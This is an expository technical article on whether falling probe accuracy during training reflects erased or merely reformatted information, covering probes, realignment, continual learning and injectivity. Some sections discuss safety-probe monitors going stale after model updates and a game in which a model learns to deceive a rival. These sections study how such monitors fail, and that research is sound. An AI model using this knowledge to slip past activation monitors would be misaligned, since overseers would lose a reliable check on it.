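# When probe accuracy falls during training: was the information erased or reformatted?

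## What can a falling probe score mean?

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. At each layer, it turns the input into a list of numbers called activations. A language model does this separately for every token (a word or a piece of one). The activations for one input at one layer and position make up a *representation*. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine every activation, in many small steps to improve its score on the training task. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in a representation should stand for, so whatever information it holds about the input is a by-product of training.

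To find out what a representation holds, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the kind of object in a photograph, from the representation alone. They run labelled examples through the network with its weights fixed, record the representations, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the others. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places in a network without changing it. The probes in that paper are *linear*: for each class, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks the class with the largest total. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one.

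*Decodability* is how well a stated kind of probe, with a stated amount of data, predicts the property. Both must be stated because the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network, as *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network's weights saved during training, and probing a series of checkpoints gives a probe curve. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) retrained RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps and more at the start. Its linear probes for grammatical properties made 97% of their total improvement in the first fifth of training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) fitted a new linear probe for each of 12 properties at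 every layer of 19 checkpoints from two Pythia models, which are open language models with a public training history. Most of the curves rise and level off. The paper notes that reading such a curve as a record of what the model acquires, and when, rests on an assumption that nobody has independently validated.

In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small image networks without labels on synthetic pictures, each generated from three known factors. In nine of ten runs, the probe score for those factors rose, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak, even though the training loss kept improving. The drop appeared with linear probes and with two kinds of nonlinear probe. Kakati concludes that the factors became harder to read, but does not claim that the information is gone.

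Information about a property is *erased*, strictly speaking, when no decoder, however powerful, could predict the property from the representation better than from the label frequencies alone. The mutual information between the property and the representation is then zero. The information is *reformatted* when it is still present but in a different place, scale or form, so that a given probe predicts the property less accurately. Training can also erase some of the information and reformat some of it.

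### A representation with two numbers

Suppose the inputs have two independent features, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. At an early checkpoint, the network stores them as the pair (a, b). A linear probe for b puts all its weight on the second number and predicts +1 when that number is positive. It scores 100%, while guessing scores 50%.

At later checkpoints a researcher has a choice of probes. A *frozen probe* is the old one, reused without change. A *refitted probe* is a new one for each checkpoint, and it may be linear or nonlinear (a small neural network, for instance). For four possible later representations, with noise-free activations and balanced data, the scores for b are these:

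| Later representation | Frozen linear probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe | What happened to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b, a) | 50% | 100% | 100% | It moved |
| (a, 0.01b) | 100%, or 50% if the probe's constant is slightly off zero | 100%, or 50% under strong regularisation | 100%, with the same weakness | It shrank |
| (a, ab) | 50% | 50% | 100% | It became nonlinear |
| (a, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | Training erased it |

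In (b, a), the frozen probe still uses the sign of the second number, which is now a, so it is right half the time. The probe is stale, but the network has lost no information. A probe can also become stale without the information moving, because a shift in the average activation can be enough to make its threshold wrong. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this in safety classifiers on updated language models, where a refitted probe separated the classes about as well as before.

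Refitting the probe does not help if b has moved intact to another layer or token, because the representation at the old site is then (a, 0). Liu and colleagues guarded against movement between layers by giving their grammatical probes a weighted sum of all layers, with the weights fitted along with the probe. Accuracy measured at a single layer can still fall because of such movement. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed a Pythia model for which item a prompt had paired with which name. The gap in accuracy between the best layer and the last one widened throughout training, to 0.317, but they warn that this does not show information disappearing at the last layer.

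A refitted probe can fail on the table's case (a, 0.01b), even though the sign of 0.01b is the sign of b. The probe now needs a weight a hundred times larger to read b, and most probes are trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages fitting chance patterns. Suppose a probe fits b by least squares with a penalty of 0.01 on the squared weights, and a and b correlate at 0.05 in the training sample, as can easily happen by chance with 400 examples. The fitted prediction is roughly 0.049a + 0.010b. Its sign is always the sign of a, so it is right half the time on new data, whereas the same probe fitted to (a, b) scores 100%. Noise can also make b hard to recover, even without regularisation. If each activation carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, no decoder can get b right more than about 54% of the time, so b is close to erased at this noise level.

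Real networks store features at unequal strengths. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that a feature's share of the variation depends on how complex it is and when the network learned it, among other things. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this skews regression and other common analyses. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a small example where a linear readout exists for a combination of two features but needs larger weights than the readout for one feature alone, so typical regularisation favours the single feature. A feature's size matters relative to the rest of the vector. If b stays fixed and a grows to 100a, a probe that first scales each vector to unit length receives almost exactly (a, 0.01b).

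The product of the two numbers in (a, ab) is always b, because a times a is 1. Yet each number on its own is independent of b. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, ends with both weights at zero and gives every example even odds. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a course exercise, runs the equivalent least-squares fit and gets the same constant answer.

A straight line can beat chance here: labelling only the point (1, 1) as +1 classifies three of the four points correctly. Logistic regression doesn't choose this line because it minimises a graded penalty rather than the number of errors, and the misclassified point lies three times as far from the boundary as the correctly classified ones. With weights of 1, the line's average loss is 1.44 bits per example, compared with 1 bit for predicting even odds.

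A network can learn this format in practice. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes recovered the colour of the disc on each square from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes for black, white or empty reached at most 75% and nonlinear ones almost 99%, while linear probes for mine, yours or empty reached 99.6%. A disc's colour is the product of whose turn it is and whose disc it is, which is the structure of (a, ab). The Othello work does not show training converting a linear format into this one, which a falling curve would require.

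Models also use other nonlinear formats. For example, some language models place the days of the week on a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this variety that a claim of linear representation is well defined only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

### When only the measurement changed

Whether a probe's score falls can also depend on the researcher's choices, especially the data used to train the probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a language model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. In a model that had learned to deceive, a probe for the true bit trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example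 above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, though it also had about twice as many training examples.

With allies, the truth and the expected answer are the same label, so the first probe could not separate them. The toy case has the same problem. A probe for b trained on (a, ab) using only examples with a = +1 will be perfect on those and wrong on every example with a = −1. A score that far below chance is a sign that related information is present, since reversing the probe's answers would make it nearly perfect.

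Refitting the probe does not remove this problem and can make it worse. When Jayabahu gave a single unchanged model 14 prompt variants, the refitted probes' scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while one frozen probe's scores ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

Pooling can also lower a probe's score, in a way that is easy to overlook. Many representations are too large to probe whole, so researchers average over positions, as Alain and Bengio did for one image network. If a property that used to appear at all 64 positions comes to appear at only one, averaging shrinks its signal 64-fold, which is similar to changing (a, b) to (a, 0.01b). The choice of layer matters too. If researchers pick the best layer anew at each checkpoint, the resulting curve tracks different parts of the network at different times. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their own earlier sweeps because they had chosen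 the layer by its accuracy on the test data.

Whether a probe's score falls can depend on which score is used. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the median accuracy of linear probes for 164 concepts stayed near its maximum, at 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end. The median margin, which measures how decisively the same probes separate the classes, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8.

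The choice of checkpoints can also affect the result, at least for methods that fit all of them jointly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used one such method to extract features from Pythia-1B, and 24.1% of the features peaked early and then decayed. In a second fit to the same model, without the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%.

### Success and failure are not symmetrical

If a probe beats the base rate on new examples, the representation contains information about the property or something correlated with it. The network may not use that information, and it may not have computed the property itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that a powerful enough probe can do that computation, and researchers have devised control tasks with random labels to detect probes that merely memorise.

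A failed probe shows only that this probe, with these data, failed. Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings face the same limit. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that decoding works only if the information is in a format the decoder can use, and that linear decoders may miss more complex formats.

Belinkov quotes early probing papers that take low accuracy to mean that a property is not represented, or not in a useful way. More cautiously, *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of all attempted probes as strong but defeasible evidence of absence. The strength of that evidence depends on how different the probes were. A thousand logistic regressions on (a, ab) would all fail, and together they would provide no more evidence than one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried decoders up to a two-layer neural network with 1,024 hidden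 units. None of them could read five of the cases, and the paper acknowledges that a larger decoder might still find structure there.

Whether information was erased or reformatted matters because papers on training often say that a network "forgot", "compressed" or "discarded" something. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained an image network to sort ten classes into two groups. They report that the network acquires information about the individual class early in training and later "forgets" it, and they connect this with a theory that networks generalise to new data because they keep only what the task needs. Their decoder was a small neural network, so a simple nonlinear format like (a, ab) is unlikely to explain the drop. But they measured a lower bound on the information present, which can fall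 even when no information is lost.

The distinction also matters to anyone who monitors a model with probes, because refitting can fix a stale probe but can't recover an erased property. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that under one training objective freshly retrained probes lost accuracy too, and infers that the information "is gone, not merely rotated". The retraining result rules out rotation, but it doesn't rule out (a, 0.01b) or (a, ab). As further support, the paper says that the objective reduces variation outside the directions the probe uses, but that also describes (a, 0.01b) unless the variation reaches zero.

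## Has the information only moved within the representation?

A frozen probe becomes outdated because training keeps changing the activations it reads. The training loss depends on the network's output and does not directly constrain how a middle layer represents information. If training rotates one layer's activations and changes the next layer's weights to match, the output stays the same, but the probe's weights still fit the old activations.

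The simplest movements are *affine*, meaning the new activations are h′ = Mh + c, where h is the old activations, M is a matrix and c is a constant vector. Such a map can rotate, stretch and shift the activations. If M is invertible, the map loses no information, and a linear probe refitted without regularisation can do as well as the original. But the score of the frozen probe, with weights w and constant t, changes from w·h + t to w·Mh + w·c + t.

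The shift c adds the same amount, w·c, to every score. In the earlier example of the representation (a, b), adding 2 to the second number makes the frozen probe for b predict +1 for every input, although its scores still rank every positive example above every negative one. This effect can be large. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim set the threshold of each safety probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts, without changing the probe's weights, brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

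A rotation is harder to repair. If (a, b) turns through an angle θ, its second number becomes a sin θ + b cos θ. That number has the same sign as b until θ reaches 45 degrees, and the same sign as a after that. A slow, steady rotation therefore leaves the frozen probe's accuracy at 100% and then drops it to 50% in one step. So a frozen probe's accuracy can fall abruptly even when the network changes gradually.

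*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured how far probe directions moved between the training stages of two Olmo language models. Between the base model and the later stages, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Among the later stages, the similarity was at least 0.998. Such angles are only a rough guide, because two probes can point in different directions and still agree if the activations barely vary along the directions where the probes differ. Shire and Kim cite a finding by Tsatsos that the angle between two models' safety directions is a poor predictor of whether a probe still works.

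### How much of the fall refitting recovers

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often probes lose accuracy after a model is updated. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and scored the unchanged probes in 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample.

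Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced the median AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.006, and none of the 840 quantized cases ended below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the variant. The frequency of such drops also depended on the property being probed. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the personal-data probes, compared with 8% of the probes that separated unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes.

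Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance, so in the typical case nearly all of the drop occurred because the old probe was out of date. The new probe may have recovered much less in some individual cases.

The answer can also differ between positions in the same model. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship in six model families. Probes trained on the base model still worked at the text's positions in the post-trained model, but worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of the six families, new probes trained on the post-trained model were also less accurate at the answer position for at least one set of texts, which staleness cannot explain.

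### Mapping one checkpoint onto another

Refitting is an imperfect test of whether information has moved, because the new labels can lead the fitting procedure to a different signal, as happened in Jayabahu's experiments with prompt variants. *Affine realignment* avoids new labels. The researcher runs the same inputs through both checkpoints and records the old activation h and the new activation h′ for each input. The researcher then uses least squares to find the matrix A and vector d that bring Ah′ + d as close as possible to h on average, and applies the old probe to new activations mapped this way. If the old accuracy returns, the information was still present and linearly readable.

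With ordinary least squares, this procedure gives exactly the same scores as a new linear regression trained on the new activations with the old probe's scores as labels. Realignment therefore can't recover information that no linear probe could read from the new activations, since an affine map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe. Like any probe, the realigned one can rely on a correlated feature, so the property should not be correlated with other features in the paired inputs.

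*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, by Hiskias Dingeto, applies this test to small language models. Probes that matched a model at one checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps in all three training runs. Probes carried over to a model trained from a different random seed also performed at chance in all six pairs. An affine map fitted without labels on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the original performance in all nine cases.

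Dingeto then restricted the map to find out how the information had moved. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can act along only one or four independent directions, recovered almost nothing. Recovering nearly all of the lost accuracy took a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64, meaning one that altered lengths or angles, as stretching and shearing do.

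A rotation may not be enough to recover the information. Suppose training changes the representation from (a, b) to (a, b + 3a). The frozen probe for b uses the sign of the second number, which now always matches the sign of a, so its accuracy is 50%. The rotation that best fits the new activations to the old ones turns the second number into roughly 0.83a + 0.55b, which still has the sign of a. An unrestricted affine map can subtract three times the first number from the second and recover b exactly.

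The nine successes are good evidence that a probe's accuracy can fall to chance while the same information remains linearly readable. The figures for rotation and rank come from only three pairs of models. Two of those pairs compare different random seeds, and only one compares an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same run, which is too little evidence to treat "about half" as a general rule for how training moves representations.

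Duan's results, which Dingeto cites as concurrent work, support the main finding on larger models. Of 216 cases in a targeted test, 111 were stale enough to need repair, and label-free realignment repaired them all by a lenient criterion, which required recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70. The most fragile probes, those for personal data, recovered much more than this, returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Duan also tried random orthogonal maps and maps fitted on shuffled pairs, in which each new activation had the wrong partner. Both made the probes worse, so the repair depended on the true correspondence between checkpoints.

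Realigning activations can restore a probe's ranking without restoring its decisions. When Shire and Kim realigned activations with a regularised regression, the AUROC held up, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case they tested. If a study reports only accuracy at a fixed threshold, this could look like a failure to recover the information.

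### When the refitted probe falls too

A stale probe sometimes explains only part of a fall. Ravulapalli and Chadha also used their name-and-item probes on a language model during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while refitted probes fell to 0.792, about half as far. The refitted probes are linear and have limited training data, so their fall may come from a format that is harder to learn. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore reject the interpretation that half of the frozen probe's fall is movement and the other half is lost information. The size of the refitted probes' fall is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper they report no detected trend for refitted probes on the same training run.

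Refitted probes failed more clearly in Dingeto's *collapse* experiment, which is the basis for the claim that information was gone. The experiment trained a model with an objective that pulls its activations towards a reconstruction made from a text explanation of them. At every strength of the objective tested, details of the input, such as the place or object in a short story, could no longer be decoded, while the model predicted text as well as before. Dingeto adds that no realignment exists.

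That holds for affine maps if the refitted probes were well trained, because any successful map would imply a linear readout that those probes could have found. The paper doesn't test for a nonlinear format. It defines a probe as a linear decoder, and its appendices report no nonlinear probe on the collapsed activations. The one small nonlinear network in the appendices was trained alongside the model in a different experiment, to keep chosen words readable. It is plausible that the information was lost, since the reconstruction omits detail and nothing in the objective rewards storing that detail in a nonlinear form, but a nonlinear probe would have tested this directly.

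In another experiment in the paper, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with extra linear classifiers that kept 64 chosen words decodable, then continued training without them. Refitted probes for those words, in two groups, fell from AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 at the start of this second stage to 0.83 and 0.85 after 250 steps, and to 0.79 and 0.81 after 2,000 steps. The last two values are close to those of a model that never had the extra classifiers. Scores for words outside the chosen set stayed flat. Dingeto words this result more carefully, calling the drop a loss of linear decodability.

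One result suggests that shrinkage, the (a, 0.01b) case, does not explain this fall. The probes carried a heavy penalty on large weights, which can make a shrunken feature hard to read, so lighter penalties should have helped if the feature had only shrunk. An earlier version of the analysis chose the best of four penalties spanning a thousandfold range, but a rerun with the heaviest penalty throughout gave the same AUROCs to three decimals, so the lighter penalties evidently did not help.

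The same ambiguity arose in earlier work on BERT, a 2018 language model that users typically fine-tune for a specific task. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, refitted linear probes after fine-tuning BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Accuracy changed mostly in the upper layers, and the size of the change depended on how they condensed a sentence into one vector. After fine-tuning RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical, they found that probes on the first token became 5.35 percentage points better at detecting swapped words, averaged over the upper layers. Probes on the average of all tokens improved by only 1.74 points.

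The attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, suggest why. In the last three layers, the first token's attention spread over more of the sentence. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge may therefore have been information that already existed at other tokens and now reached the first one. If information instead moved from the first token to others, a probe that reads only the first token would lose accuracy, and the loss could be mistaken for forgetting.

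Pooling did not explain every fall in the study. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, probe accuracy at detecting swapped words fell by 7.22 points with the first token and by 4.87 with the average. On a test of whether two clauses were in the right order, accuracy fell by 0.63 points with the first token and by 3.83 with the average. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning removed the linguistic knowledge or only made it impossible to separate linearly.

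Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, grouped the representations of words by label and measured the distances between the groups. Fine-tuning pushed the groups for its own task apart, in different directions and by different distances. But much of the overall arrangement survived. Even in the upper layers, the distances between groups before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5.

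Fine-tuning on one task can also push together groups that another task needs to tell apart. Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same tag, whereas a second task is to label each preposition's function. After BERT was trained on the tags, each of the 40 function labels lay closer to its nearest neighbour than before, and the accuracy of a refitted two-layer neural network on the second task fell from 87.75% to 83.24%. Zhou and Srikumar describe such changes as adding or removing information, but they also report that linear boundaries could still separate the function labels in the data. That is only weak evidence that the information survived, since a linear boundary over 768 activations can separate many small datasets by chance. But narrower gaps alone can lower even a nonlinear probe's accuracy on new examples, so the fall does not establish that fine-tuning erased anything.

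### Forgetting and drift in continual learning

In continual learning, a network trains on one task after another, and its accuracy on the early tasks usually collapses. Each task often has its own output layer on top of a shared representation. The first task's output layer stops changing when the second task begins, so it then acts as a frozen linear probe. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) points out that reordering the features would ruin that layer's accuracy without losing any knowledge. The paper proposes measuring forgetting by the change in a refitted linear probe's accuracy instead.

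In one experiment, an image network trained on ten tasks of ten classes each. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% by the end, but a refitted probe reached 64.8%. Relative to the original 82.2%, refitting recovered 44 of the 61 points lost. The other 17 points are a loss of linear decodability that an affine map of the representation cannot explain. A network four times as wide ended with nearly the same accuracy on the first task, 21.2%, but its refitted probe reached 70.5%.

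In a two-task experiment, the loss was mostly in the upper layers. Accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%, while the accuracy of refitted probes fell by 5.7 points at the top of the network and hardly at all lower down. Davari and colleagues compared this with earlier measurements of centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two representations match up to rotation and uniform scaling. The score at the top of the network was only 0.22. Uneven stretching and shearing lower this linear alignment score even though a refitted probe can undo them, so a low score is not a measure of lost information.

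Refitted probes can also make forgetting look too mild. A probe can use general visual features even in a network that never saw the first task, so part of the 64.8% may not reflect memory of that task. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a similar argument from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe does not straightforwardly show that meaningful task knowledge remains. According to *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), Hess and colleagues found that even seemingly mild forgetting in the representation makes continual learning less effective. A realignment test partly addresses the concern about general features, because it checks whether the old features themselves can be recovered. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) used one on networks that had learned a sequence of image tasks, and linear alignment restored a substantial fraction of the information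 about individual concepts.

Representations can also move when the network forgets nothing. Neuroscientists use the term *representational drift* when the brain activity that accompanies a familiar stimulus or action changes over days and weeks while behaviour stays stable. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, reproduced this pattern in artificial networks that kept training on stored examples of old tasks. An image network kept its accuracy on the first task, yet its activations for the same test images became less and less similar to the original ones, especially in later layers. The images of each class stayed clustered, and the pattern of similarities between images was much more stable than the activations themselves. A probe frozen after the first task could lose accuracy in such a network even though the network still performs the task. Adding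 a penalty that held the old representation in place made the network learn new tasks less well.

Noise in training can cause drift that does more damage. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar where several interchangeable expressions stand for the same hidden symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of these expressions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expressions, but continued to represent them like their synonyms for orders of magnitude more steps. Eventually that resemblance faded too. The time this took scaled with the inverse square of the learning rate, as expected when random changes to the weights accumulate.

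This late change was more than a rotation. Luo and colleagues compared the representations of two inputs at the same checkpoint, and rotating both together would have left their similarity almost unchanged. The models also became worse at using the abandoned expressions in a prompt to predict what follows. But the symbol may still be identifiable from each representation, even though the two have become less similar. A probe trained only on the retained expressions would then fail on the abandoned ones, while a probe trained on both could still succeed.

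## Can training destroy information in a network's activations?

Information theory gives an exact meaning to the claim that training has destroyed information in a network's activations. It also shows that destruction in this strict sense is much rarer than falling accuracy in refitted probes suggests.

The *entropy* of a property Y measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at the representation. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

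H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over all possible values. A property that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is +1 for nine inputs in ten has about 0.47 bits. The *conditional entropy* H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows the representation Z. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

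The mutual information between Y and Z is zero when they are independent, which is strict erasure, and it equals H(Y) when Z determines Y. In the earlier example with two features, every representation except (a, 0) contains the full bit of information about b. A network that keeps only the average, (a + b)/2, loses part of that information. Half the time the average is +1 or −1, which reveals b. Otherwise it is 0, and b could be either value. The average therefore contains half a bit about b, and the best possible decoder is right 75% of the time.

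A probe provides a lower bound on mutual information. Let L be the average loss in bits of a probe that outputs probabilities for the labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the identity

H(Y) − L = I(Y;Z) − D,

where D is the average divergence between the true label probabilities and those of the probe. D is never negative and is zero only for a perfect probe. So if H(Y) − L falls between two checkpoints, either the information decreased or the probe became a worse approximation of the truth.

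### The data-processing inequality

A network computes the representation Z from the input X, so Z cannot contain more information about a property than X does. This is the *data-processing inequality*, I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X), and its proof takes only a few lines. The information that X and Z together provide about Y can be split in two ways:

I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z).

Each sum counts what one variable reveals and then what the other adds. Someone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from Z, so I(Y;Z|X) = 0. It follows that

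I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;X|Z),

and the subtracted term is never negative. That term is exactly the amount lost, namely what the input would still reveal about Y to someone who already has the representation.

The inequality sets a ceiling on the information but no floor. A network that gives the same output for every input satisfies it too.

If a layer depends on the input only through the layer below, it cannot contain more information about Y than the layer below does. This limit applies to the layer as a whole. At a single token, information about Y can increase from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

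Checkpoints are not ordered in this way, because each one computes its activations from the input using its own weights, not from the activations of an earlier checkpoint. A network that represents its input as (a, 0) after 1,000 steps can represent it as (a, b) after 2,000, because b was always in the input. The inequality is therefore compatible with a probe accuracy curve of any shape and gives no reason to expect that information lost during training will stay lost.

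### Why exact loss is rare

A map from inputs to representations is *injective* if different inputs always produce different representations. The input X is then also a function of the representation Z, so applying the data-processing inequality in the opposite direction gives I(Y;X) ≤ I(Y;Z), and the two quantities must be equal. If the network is injective at every checkpoint, I(Y;Z) stays constant throughout training for every property Y of the input. Any rise or fall in a probe's estimate then comes entirely from D, the probe's own error.

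A network can lose injectivity without erasing a property. If only two inputs out of a million share a representation, only those two become indistinguishable. Training erases a balanced property such as b only if each representation comes from inputs with b = +1 and b = −1 in equal proportions, so every input must share its representation with at least one input that has the opposite value of b.

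Pimentel and colleagues applied this to probing by assuming that BERT gives every word in every sentence a different vector. There are only countably many sentences, but a continuous space has uncountably many vectors, so two words are infinitely unlikely to share exactly the same one. Under this assumption, BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. This can be shown without a probe, and they describe their theorem as a cynical statement about the search for syntax in such representations.

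Real probes fell short of this ideal in their experiments, which compared BERT with fastText, a model that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because each one identifies the word. But in six of eleven languages, probes extracted slightly more from fastText. For Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.23 bits with fastText and 0.36 bits with BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these reversals to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data, and they recommend that researchers study how easy information is to extract instead of how much there is.

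### The injectivity theorem

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that each input has a unique representation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-style language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The theorem does not directly cover BERT, which has a different design. In decoder-only models, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The theorem concerns the last token's representation, r(s; θ), where s is the prompt and θ is all the weights. With probability one, no two different prompts up to the maximum length share this representation, either at the start of training or after any finite number of steps.

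The proof first shows that r(s; θ) is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and tanh are real-analytic. So is each component of the transformers in question, provided that the activation function (the nonlinear function applied to each unit) is too. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so r(s; θ), which combines these components, is real-analytic in the weights.

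For two different prompts, s and s′, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their representations. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, which is a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the weights can reduce the last representation to the token's embedding (its initial vector) plus a marker of its position. If they differ only in earlier tokens, a single attention head can carry the first differing token to the last position.

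Developers draw a network's initial weights from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so the chance that the weights land in a set with no volume is zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the chance that even one pair collides is also zero.

Training by gradient descent also has zero probability of moving the weights into a collision. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and L is now the training loss. This map is also real-analytic, and so is the determinant of its Jacobian, the factor by which the step stretches or shrinks small volumes of weight space. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this determinant is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. Elsewhere, the step can shrink a region of possible weights but can't reduce it to zero volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after the step, so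 the probability of a collision remains zero. The same reasoning applies to every later step, and to training on small batches in any order.

The theorem does not limit how close two representations can get. If training halves the second number in (a, b) every thousand steps, that number never reaches zero, so b remains perfectly recoverable in principle, but after 50,000 steps the number has shrunk by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

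The proof also assumes exact real numbers, which computers do not use, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It covers gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens the same embedding, can also break injectivity.

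To check real models, Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts and compared the last-token representations of every pair, about 5 billion in total. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the network and 0.620 at the last layer. In a second test, on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest representations, added every possible next token to each and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Storing the weights at 4-bit or 8-bit precision produced no collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also rounded the activations of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models to 8 bits and found no exact collisions in large sets of prompts.

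These tests are good evidence that ordinary prompts keep distinct representations, but they can't show that all possible prompts do. In some real models, many prompts must share a representation because there are more possible prompts than possible representations. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 768 activations per token, so at 16 bits each, one representation can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and its limit of 1,024 tokens allow about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² prompts. Nearly all of the prompts that must share a representation are meaningless strings.

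### Where information is really lost

ReLU can erase information completely, even with perfect arithmetic. A unit that computes ReLU(b − 2) outputs zero whether b is +1 or −1. The same happens if the 2 is changed to 2.01, so the weights that erase b fill a region of nonzero volume, and training can move the network into it. This is why the theorem requires smooth activation functions.

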